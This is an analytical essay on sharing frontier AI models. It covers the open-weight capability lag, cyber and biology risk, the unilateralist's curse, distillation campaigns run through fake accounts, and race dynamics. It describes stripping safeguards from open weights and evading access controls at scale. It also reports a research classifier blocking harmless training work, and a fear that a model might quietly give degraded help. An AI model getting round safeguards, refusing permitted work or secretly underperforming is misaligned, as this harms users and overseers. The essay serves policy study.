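On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best public models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that a closed model had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Raschka counted from the date the closed model became public. Its developer may have had the same ability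 in private for months before that, so an ability that a company never shares could stay scarce for longer.

The lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI put the average at around three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. This suggests that some open-weight models do better on familiar tests than they would on new work.

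Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier in cybersecurity. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reported a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two results come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap has widened again. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also reports that open-weight models cost less to use. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheaper models didn't always get as far.

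Open-weight developers can lengthen the lag on purpose. Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before publishing the weights (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anyone who downloads the weights can still remove those safeguards.

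Even if nobody published weights, dangerous abilities would spread as training got cheaper. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, an essay by Heim and Pilz for the research organization GovAI, gives the example of a program that classifies images with 93% accuracy, which cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The computation a dollar could buy doubled about every two years as chips improved, and the computation needed for training halved every nine months as algorithms improved. Together these trends halve the cost roughly every six and a half months.

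Heim and Pilz use the term "critical period" for the time between a leading developer discovering an ability and that ability becoming widespread. Falling costs help the leaders as well, since the same budget buys them a better model, so they usually stay ahead. Defenders can therefore use the best current models to protect against earlier ones, but only if they have access to the current models.

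The critical period for Mythos is hard to estimate. A lag of six or seven months from April would have ended in October or November 2026. But if Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, and open-weight developers only keep pace with the trend, they would not catch up until about the middle of 2027. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, which falls between the two. AISI warned that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat Mythos's jump.

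*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) was probably premature in agreeing with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that it was already too late to keep AI's hacking abilities from malicious users. In June, GLM-5.2, then the leading open-weight model, was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, according to CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI. Withholding models to gain a few months' delay is valuable only if defenders have access to them and use the time to patch quickly enough.

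Patching is slow even after someone writes the fix, because users still have to receive it. In October, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman et al., 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could turn published browser fixes into working attacks before users got the update. So many critical flaws came to light that month that people named it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to materialize. So many disclosures could also mean that defenders are finding more flaws, and Lambert's best guess was that work to patch the internet had sped up.

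### Why biology is different

Nearly every organization has software to defend, and defending it takes the same skills as attacking it. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. For cyber, D is therefore large for many recipients, and often larger than the risk they add.

Few organizations need a model that can help design a dangerous virus. A hospital can protect its patients with vaccines, ventilation and masks without knowing how to make the disease. Some vaccine developers, public health laboratories and safety testers may have a good reason to ask for such abilities, but for almost everyone else D is close to zero. Defense is also slower than in cybersecurity, because a software update can't protect a human body. Heim and Pilz warn that biotechnology may favor attackers so much that even a better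 model might not protect people from a worse one.

The possible harm is also much greater. If the misuse in the worked example caused a pandemic that did $10 trillion of damage, even an added chance a thousand times smaller would mean $32 million in expected harm, ten times the original figure. A good security record is weak evidence that this risk is acceptable, because hundreds of vetted organizations could go years without an accident even if the risk were too high.

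Withholding a frontier model doesn't remove the biological danger. Heim and Pilz point out that some specialized biology models may need little computing power to train. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports on tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks and refused none of the dual-use ones. These alternatives raise P₀, which reduces the risk that one more vetted organization adds. But they don't justify generous access for an organization that has no defensive use for the model.

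### If outsiders are a fifth as numerous as staff

A participant in the LessWrong discussion of model access argued that a developer should be able to give access to, say, a fifth as many outsiders as employees without raising the actual risk much, for fine-tuning as well as ordinary use. The participant also expected companies to rely less on trusting their own staff over time, and to build systems that stay safe even if an adversary gets an employee's access. Outsiders could then use the same systems.

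Giving access to a small number of outsiders adds little misuse risk if they are no riskier than employees. Suppose 1,000 employees each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing serious misuse in a year, which makes about 1% in total. Adding 200 similar outsiders raises the total to 1.2%. But if each outsider is five times as risky as an employee, the total doubles to 2%. If those outsiders also work at ten organizations, each with a 0.1% chance per year of a break-in that lets criminals use the model, the total reaches about 3%.

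Outsiders could be safer than employees in some ways. They may have access to the model only through a monitored service, while some employees can also reach the weights or switch off the safeguards. But a developer can't easily inspect an outsider's computer, and it has to rely on the security of the outsider's employer. The claim that outsiders could be safer is most convincing for a small number of named researchers who follow the same rules as staff, ideally on the developer's own systems.

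Project Glasswing was much bigger than that. If Lindner is right that thousands of people had access, the developer would need 10,000 employees using the model for even 2,000 outsiders to equal just a fifth of its staff. The number of outsiders is too large to ignore, so the case for Glasswing has to rest on the attacks it prevents.

Judging the added risk by this ratio also assumes that the risk from staff is acceptable. A fifth more risk may be tolerable for an ordinary hacking tool. But if staff can already use a model that could help cause a pandemic, and the chance that one of them misuses it is 1% a year, the developer should reduce that chance before giving anyone else access.

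## How risk changes with the number of holders

One vetted organization may add little risk, but a developer that gives access to one usually gives it to many, and the total risk can grow for two reasons that people often confuse. First, well-meaning holders may disagree about whether a step is safe, and the most optimistic can take it without the others. Second, each holder has some chance of being malicious or careless. But more holders can make everyone safer if they can stop one another.

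### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of them think it too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. One scientist's misjudgment is enough to release the information, even though nobody in the story means any harm.

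In the model, everyone wants what is best for all, anyone can act alone, and the true value of acting, V\*, is the same whoever does it. Nobody knows V\*. Each person's estimate of it includes a random error, independent of everyone else's, that makes the estimate as likely to be too high as too low. Each person acts if their estimate is positive.

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, so the step is harmful by about as much as people typically misjudge it. One person deciding alone takes it 16% of the time. If five people can each take it, all five have to hold back to prevent it. Each holds back 84% of the time, so all five do so only 42% of the time, and at least one acts 58% of the time. The general formula is:

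P = 1 − F(−V\*)^N

Here P is the chance that at least one person acts, N is the number of people who can, and F(−V\*) is the chance that any one of them holds back. P is about 50% with four people and 97% with twenty.

The curse is strongest for close calls. If the true value is −2, one person acts 2% of the time, while at least one person in a group of five acts 11% of the time. If the step is good, extra people help, because somebody will take it even if the others are too cautious.

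The name "unilateralist's curse" comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value. Bostrom and colleagues also give a real example that resembles the argument over AI access. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at The Progressive, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that secrecy let a security elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publishing it was a mistake.

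### How to lift the curse

They propose a "principle of conformity" under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. They suggest three ways to do this.

People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, but they may not know who else is in the same position, and they may still disagree afterwards. Sometimes the information itself is dangerous, so a developer that discovers a hazardous training method can't easily ask its rivals whether to publish it.

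People can also correct their own estimates by asking what the step would be worth if they were the most optimistic person in the group. In one version of the model, where good and bad steps are equally common, each of four people should act only if their estimate is above 1, rather than above 0. By the formula, this cuts the chance that someone takes a step worth −1 from 50% to 9%, while the chance that someone takes a step worth +1 is still 94%.

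Alternatively, people can keep their own opinions but let the law or a majority vote decide, or guess how such a vote would go and follow that. Letting the tallest person decide would also remove the bias, but nobody would accept that rule. American microbiologists took a more sensible approach in 1974. They paused research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety rules, which they did at the Asilomar conference the next year.

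Limiting a vote to those who can take the step tilts it toward enthusiasts. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people are unable to take the step only because they thought it was a bad idea and never developed the means. A vote among frontier AI developers would have this problem, and would also leave out nearly everyone the decision affects.

### Malice and accidents

No disagreement is necessary for a criminal to steal an account or for an employee to sell access. If each of n holders has the same independent chance p of causing a serious incident in a year, the chance of at least one incident is:

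1 − (1 − p)^n

If each holder independently has a 0.1% chance of causing an incident, the chance of at least one incident is 4.9% with 50 holders and 63% with 1,000. Project Glasswing had about 50 partners by late May.

The formula looks like the one for the unilateralist's curse, but p has a different source. In the curse, p comes from people honestly misjudging whether a particular step is good, so better information lowers it, and extra people do no harm if the step is good. Here p comes from bad intentions, weak security and carelessness. A debate among the holders would not lower it, because a thief would ignore the result.

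The formula also gives only the probability that at least one incident occurs. This is the right measure for the theft of a model's weights, since a second theft matters much less than the first. For separate attacks on banks or hospitals, the expected number of incidents matters more, and it rises in proportion to the number of holders.

### Which decisions fit which effect

If an honest meeting of all the holders could have prevented the harm, the curse is probably at work. It applies when a researcher publishes a dangerous method, a developer releases weights, or a company starts a risky experiment that its rivals have decided against. It can also apply when someone removes a model's safeguards, sincerely believing that an unrestricted model is good for research or free speech. A fraudster who removes the same safeguards belongs under malice, along with rogue employees, account thieves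 and the careless security tests that reached real companies' systems.

The number of people who can act depends on the decision. Giving fifty companies access through a monitored service creates fifty new chances of a stolen account but no new chances of a weight release, because none of the companies has the weights. Only developers with a comparable model, and anyone they have given a copy to, can decide to release weights.

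Several developers release open-weight models, and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that each relies solely on its own judgment, without shared standards. Once a model is released, practically anyone can remove its safeguards, and Hugging Face already hosts thousands of open-weight models without them.

One release also changes the next developer's decision. In August 2025, OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on practical biological know-how, and it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed comparably. When comparable open-weight models are already available, a developer can fairly argue that releasing its own adds little risk, so the first developer to release may in effect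 decide for the others.

### Do careful people escape the curse?

The unilateralist's curse depends on people acting on their own estimates without allowing for what others think. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online essay, argues that rational people wouldn't do this. Someone deciding whether to publish a risky paper should notice that the decision matters only if nobody else publishes. If nobody else would, they must all have doubts, which is a reason not to publish. But if everyone holds back for this reason, their silence is no evidence about the paper, and the person should go back to trusting their own impression. The stable solution is for people who favor publication to publish only some of the time.

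In the essay's example, fifteen people each have an impression of whether a paper should be published, and each impression is right 75% of the time. The essay's equations imply that someone who favors publication should go ahead about 15% of the time. A harmful paper then comes out 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone follows their impression. If that 15% is recalculated for each group size, the risk levels off as the group grows instead of rising to certainty.

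That is a big improvement, but 43% is still high. One person deciding alone would publish a harmful paper 25% of the time, and a majority vote of the fifteen would do so less than 2% of the time. Voting works far better, a point also made in the essay.

Real people also find this reasoning difficult. *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (Esponda and Vespa, 2014) reports a voting experiment in which subjects had to work out what it would mean if their vote were decisive. Between 50% and 80% got it wrong, depending on the feedback they received. An earlier version, *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* (2012), found that experience and hints didn't correct the mistake. However, Ward's *Essays in Experimental Economics* found that many subjects behaved as if they understood the point in several voting games, but largely failed in another.

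The essay also cites a study of US federal auctions that found firms were impressively rational. But those firms could learn from many auctions, whereas AI developers make few release decisions of this size and may not find out for years whether they were right.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks institutions often solve the problem. For example, a researcher can safely propose a doubtful malaria drug because many later tests exist to catch side effects. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and says future AI fits all three categories.

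### The case for acting alone

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, argues the opposite, noting that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else from doing something. Bostrom and colleagues themselves take seriously the objection that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, but a vote among people with the same security clearance would probably have gone against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that a wider vote that included the public might have supported Ellsberg.

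A 2013 draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas) warns that conformity could help already powerful groups coordinate, a worry missing from the published paper. Its example is a cartel of mafia bosses, which is less dangerous to everyone else if any boss might walk out at any time.

At AI companies, a norm against acting alone is valuable when it deters someone from publishing a dangerous model's weights. But if executives are planning to misuse a model, the same norm would discourage the one employee who wants to report them. A company can reasonably ask its staff never to leak weights, but it shouldn't ask them to get their colleagues' agreement before reporting a crime to a regulator.

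### When mistakes and failures come together

Both formulas assume that holders fail independently, but developers hire from the same universities, read the same research and face similar commercial pressure. If five developers all overestimate the value of a release for the same reason, their opinions contain less information than five independent ones.

Developers may also increasingly get advice from similar models. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026), 28 language models cast 174,384 votes to approve or reject facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and answers to trick questions. Among the open-weight models, errors had a correlation of about 0.6 across different model families. When the same model answered repeatedly, the correlation was typically almost 1, so taking the majority of three answers barely helped.

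If the errors in the five-person example also have a correlation of 0.6, the chance that at least one person takes the harmful step falls from 58% to 38%. But correlation weakens both the curse and its remedies. By Li and Hai's formula, at this correlation, even an infinitely large committee of judges who are each right 80% of the time would still be wrong about 14% of the time. The 0.6 figure comes from models answering test questions, so the correlation among executives deciding about a release could be quite different.

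Accidents can also have a common cause. Suppose all fifty holders depend on one supplier, and a break-in there would compromise them all. If that is the only danger and it has a 0.1% chance of happening, the chance of any incident falls from 4.9% to 0.1%, but the incident would be fifty times as large. The expected number of compromised holders is the same. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that many AI agents will run on a small number of similar models, which makes simultaneous failures more likely.

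### What contracts and revocation can do

Developers can limit what holders do through contracts, monitoring and the threat of cutting off access. If these measures reduced each holder's yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.02%, fifty holders would together pose a 1% risk a year instead of 4.9%. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers prevents recipients from releasing them, even if they believe release is justified.

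These controls can't take back a published method, and they stop working once the developer releases the weights. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers open-weight models harder to keep safe for this reason. Critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, answer that rules based on this argument could protect the largest companies from competition.

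Amodei is right about the mechanics, but whoever can revoke access also has power over the people who are supposed to act as a check. An auditor who could lose access for any reason may hesitate to publish an embarrassing finding. The threat is much smaller if the company can revoke access only after someone outside it confirms misuse.

### When one holder can block another

The independent-risk formula treats every attempt at harm as successful. If other holders can stop half of them, fifty holders at 0.1% each pose a 2.5% risk. To keep the total risk from rising as the group grows, the defense has to improve. Going from ten holders to fifty multiplies the attempts by five, so the extra holders have to stop 80% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded.

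On hacking, Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that additional defenders cover software, languages and jurisdictions that more copies of one defender's work would not reach. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses simulations of a defender and an attacker to compare giving a new AI model to the defender first with giving it to both at once. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, giving it to the defender first was better in 95% of simulations. These simulations assume that only the defender gets the early version, and Commey's model leaves out leaks from chosen recipients, so neither shows how many recipients a developer can trust.

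Blocking is much less effective against harms that nobody can reverse or quickly contain. Forty-nine responsible holders can't take back what a fiftieth has published, and they may not be able to stop an engineered virus.

### Powers to act and powers to veto

Another holder can make a harmful step more or less likely, depending on whose agreement the step requires. The table applies the model to five people, with a true value of −1 for the harmful step and +1 for the beneficial one.

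| Who has to favor the step | Harmful step happens, independent errors | Harmful step happens, correlation of 0.6 | Beneficial step happens, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, who decides alone | 16% | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of the five | 58% | 38% | 99.99% |
| At least three of the five | 3% | 12% | 97% |
| All five | 0.01% | 2.4% | 42% |

When any holder can act alone, each new holder is one more who could take a harmful step. Requiring everyone to agree gives each new holder a veto, which prevents harmful steps but also many good ones. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, and give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Li and Hai show that a group should require more approvals when a wrong approval would do more harm. A rule that suits the release of a hacking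 tool may therefore be far too lax for a model that can design biological viruses.

A sole holder is safer than five people who can each act alone, at least when the danger is an honest mistake, and this is a real argument for keeping a dangerous model in few hands. But the sole holder still makes the mistake 16% of the time, with nobody to catch it, and will face many such decisions. If ten such harmful steps come up over the years and its errors are independent, it has an 82% chance of taking at least one. Bad intentions are a worse problem than honest mistakes because better information won't correct them.

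*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) gives a mild example in which Anthropic changed a model's behavior without telling users, then reversed course after researchers criticized it. Konwinski objects less to the decision than to the company's belief that it was entitled to make it. Researchers could object once they knew about the change, but they are less likely to find out about a change to a model that only insiders use.

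Seizing power differs from publishing weights because other people can resist it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each holder has a 1% chance of attempting it and every other holder has an independent 50% chance of stopping any attempt. With one holder, the chance of a successful takeover is 1%. With two it is still about 1%, because the second holder roughly doubles the chance of an attempt but halves its chance of success. With five it falls to about 0.3%. But if each holder has only a 10% chance of stopping an attempt, five holders raise the risk to about 3.3%.

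Sharing a model limits the developer's insiders only if the recipients can obstruct them. Fifty companies that use a model to scan their own software may make a hacking campaign harder, but they have no authority over the developer's executives. Five auditors with usage logs and the right to alert a regulator might be a much stronger check, while creating a tenth as many opportunities for account theft.

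The number of developers also affects risk. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging all Western efforts to build human-level AI. A merger would give thieves fewer systems to attack, but it might provoke more serious attacks. Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

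The effect of a veto also depends on what it covers. Suppose a government agency and a company's safety team, security team, board and lawyers can each block the release of an AI system, but none of them can block its use inside the company. In the five-person model, they would stop a beneficial release 58% of the time, and insiders would keep using the system each time. A veto over release protects the public from outside users, but protecting it from insiders also requires a veto over internal use.

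## How sharing affects competitors and the race

A rival developer can use another company's model to write code, run experiments and prepare training data for its own next model, or it can copy the model's abilities through distillation. If access helps rivals catch up, no single company can get far ahead, but the leader may also feel it has less time to be careful.

### Two ways to catch up

In distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) answers a large set of tasks, and a developer trains a weaker model (the student) to give similar answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The teacher's reasoning, the text it writes while working toward an answer, is especially valuable because the student can learn the method as well as the result.

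Cutting off access works better against a rival that uses the model for research than against one that distills it, because the distiller keeps every answer it has saved. The rival doing research loses its assistant, though it keeps whatever it has already built. Distillation mainly helps companies that are behind, since the distilled model learns to imitate the original, while research help could take a strong rival past the leader.

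Distillers usually need far more answers than auditors do. An auditor who sends 1,000 requests a day would take more than a year to reach 400,000, the size of the smallest campaign in the table below. A cap on use therefore makes it much harder to copy a model through a small vetted group's accounts, whether the copier is a member of the group or someone who stole an account. The cap isn't a complete defense, since Anthropic found in experiments that distillation can bring large gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

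### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China, so Chinese developers have used resellers that run networks of fake accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), three companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

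Anthropic later reported larger numbers. In a June letter to two US senators, it attributed 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts over about six weeks to people linked to Alibaba, as reported in eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them.

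| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 on the busiest days |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | no figure given |
| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
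| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to who was most active. DeepSeek averaged more than three times as many exchanges a day as Moonshot. The Alibaba figure overlaps with the one in the June letter, so adding them would count the overlap twice.

Not every exchange became training data. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own models' work, though they saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. The other two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax, relied partly on resellers. SenseTime bought saved conversations, and MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company.

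Several companies also used Claude as a research assistant. Alibaba used it to develop its training infrastructure and study new model designs, and Z.ai used it to grade its models' answers and filter training data. A determined rival can therefore use the same accounts for both routes.

All of these figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest and identified the culprits itself. OpenAI has made accusations too. In February it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

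Every distillation campaign Anthropic described targeted models that anyone outside the restricted countries could buy. The company had seen no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which were available only to vetted organizations. This is some evidence that vetted access makes distillation harder, although a small, careful campaign would be the hardest kind to notice.

### How much distillation helps

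Anthropic distilled Claude Opus 4.8 in two ways to test how much its reasoning helps a student model, according to the Chinese-language report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026). A student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning therefore lowered the student's score by 8.6 points, but the student could still solve most of the problems.

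How far Chinese developers depend on distillation is harder to establish. US agencies described it as "the core, not merely a supplement" of the companies' development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. Its spokesperson said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation to learn from one another's models (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The technique is common, but that doesn't address the complaint about fake accounts and stolen payment cards. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published counts don't measure how much distillation matters to Chinese AI as a whole.

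In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) presented early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers could collect by about 90 to 99 percent. This provides a partial test of whether Chinese developers depend on that data, because if they do, their progress should slow. There is one sign that it has. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed a planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and that a person familiar with the matter partly blamed the safeguards.

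One delay and one anonymous source are weak evidence. Z.ai released another model, GLM-5.4, the same month, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was only about three months behind the best public models. But Moonshot may have trained Kimi on answers collected before the defenses improved, so the models that Chinese companies release in 2027 will be a better test.

The defenses cost money because distillers are paying customers. Anthropic gave up what it called meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens (the word fragments by which companies bill for AI use). It also warned that distillers can move to a less protected model. Z.ai had already done this while developing GLM-5.3. It tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable, abandoned the attempt because of the safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. One developer's defenses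 therefore achieve little if its competitors don't match them.

Distillation also contributes to proliferation. Anthropic found that a student model can pick up dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the answers it learns from contain little about those subjects, and that the teacher's safeguards don't carry over. If the developer then publishes the student's weights, anyone can use those abilities.

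### The official response

The US government spent most of 2026 publicizing the problem. In April, Michael Kratsios of the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department asked its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments, according to TechRadar. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

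Fortune (2026) reported in June that export controls restricted chips but didn't cover large-scale distillation. A rule that took effect on 19 November addresses computing power rather than distillation. It requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers anywhere in the world that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

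Anthropic argued in February that chip controls also limit distillation, because a company needs chips to collect another model's answers at scale and train on them. The new rule may slow Chinese developers more than the distillation safeguards do. People who spoke to The Business Times said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. China has threatened countermeasures if the US acts against Chinese AI companies in the name of stopping distillation.

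### Blocking outsiders' AI research

Anthropic also tries to stop people from using Fable for frontier AI research, even if they have legitimate accounts. Automatic classifiers check requests and block those that look like work on advanced models. They may also block safety researchers, who train models, alter their designs and measure the results just as competitors do.

One outside researcher found Fable unusable for some projects because it blocked anything to do with pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, even for toy models. The researcher had the impression that unusual model designs also triggered the classifier, and suspected that the blocks had more to do with competition than safety. Another researcher used Fable for a lot of work on small models, including unusual designs, without a refusal. A third tried to trigger the block and mostly failed. The classifier may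 have been reacting to something earlier in the first researcher's conversation, so these reports don't show how often it blocks harmless work.

Uncertainty also did harm. The first researcher stopped using Fable for this work because they feared it might quietly give bad help on requests it didn't refuse. In the case Konwinski described, Anthropic had changed a model's behavior without telling users. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had no version of Fable without the research restrictions when one of its staff discussed the matter. Security specialists could apply to both Anthropic and OpenAI for looser cyber safeguards, but the people in this discussion knew of no similar program for AI research.

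These restrictions slow outsiders but not Anthropic, so they protect its lead. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on how the company uses that lead.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

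A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. Here e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. If e is 1, a team finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, it doesn't care who wins.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader's safety is then:

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

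With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. It would prefer to be more careful, but if it chose 0.5, the second team could overtake it by choosing a little under 0.2. The second team would accept the resulting risk of just over 80% because losing is worth nothing to it. Close competition is therefore dangerous even when no team is reckless by nature.

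What the teams know also matters. The table applies the model's equations to teams with full enmity and capabilities from 0 to 2, a range in which differences in skill can matter up to twice as much as abandoning all safety.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
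| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is slightly behind can work out exactly how much safety to give up, whereas a team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has less reason to cut corners because it can't tell whether doing so would win the race. But if enmity between teams is mild and cutting corners matters more than skill, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own, although complete ignorance is still safest.

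In this model, sharing an AI that can do research shrinks the lead, because rivals get the same tool, but it could also reduce enmity, because losing is less disastrous for a company that will be able to use the winner's model. If sharing cuts a lead of 0.3 to 0.1 and leaves enmity at 1, safety falls from 0.3 to 0.1. If it also cuts enmity to 0.25, safety rises to 0.4. Sharing improves safety only when it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

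The model omits the danger of a winner abusing its power. A team that wins safely and then seizes control of a country counts as a complete success for that team and no disaster for anyone else. The model also gives each team one decision and a fixed capability, whereas real developers can spend more, slow down or agree on rules. It is a good account of why a narrow lead can be dangerous, but it can't show that a wide lead is good for the world.

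Bostrom returned to the subject in 2017, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, and concluded that the effects of openness depend on what developers share. Openness about safety methods and a project's goals looked beneficial. Sharing source code, scientific results and perhaps information about capabilities could make the race closer around the time advanced AI arrives. A developer several months ahead can use a safety method that delays its AI or makes it less capable, but one only a few days ahead might lose the race by doing so. Bostrom expected more openness to be mostly good in the short term.

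Sharing access to a finished model is different from sharing source code and science, which Bostrom discussed, because the recipients don't learn how to build the model. This difference matters less when the model can do AI research, because recipients can then use it to help build the next one.

### Removing the reward for racing

Both of these works take the prize for winning the race as given. A September 2026 proposal called internal model transparency aims to reduce that prize. Once a developer started using a model internally, it would have to let researchers at rival companies use it too. The developer could keep its weights and methods secret, but nobody could use a private model to get ahead.

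By the time the proposal came out, about 1,400 employees of frontier developers had signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Suppose Google DeepMind concentrates on science and Anthropic on coding. DeepMind's Gemini gets an A for scientific research and a B− for coding, while Anthropic's Claude gets an A− for coding. If the companies don't share their models, Anthropic can use Claude's coding skill to build a new Claude that gets an A+ for science. DeepMind then loses in its own specialty because Anthropic had the better tool for AI research, so DeepMind has to automate AI research too.

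If Anthropic shares Claude, DeepMind's researchers can use the same model as Anthropic's own. DeepMind also has better scientific data, which it doesn't have to share, so it can use Claude to build a better science model than Anthropic can. Anthropic has paid for a coding advantage that helps DeepMind just as much. Each company would prefer to let another build the expensive research tool and spend its own money on data or other strengths. If they all think this way, they invest less in automating AI research, and progress slows even though no one has required it.

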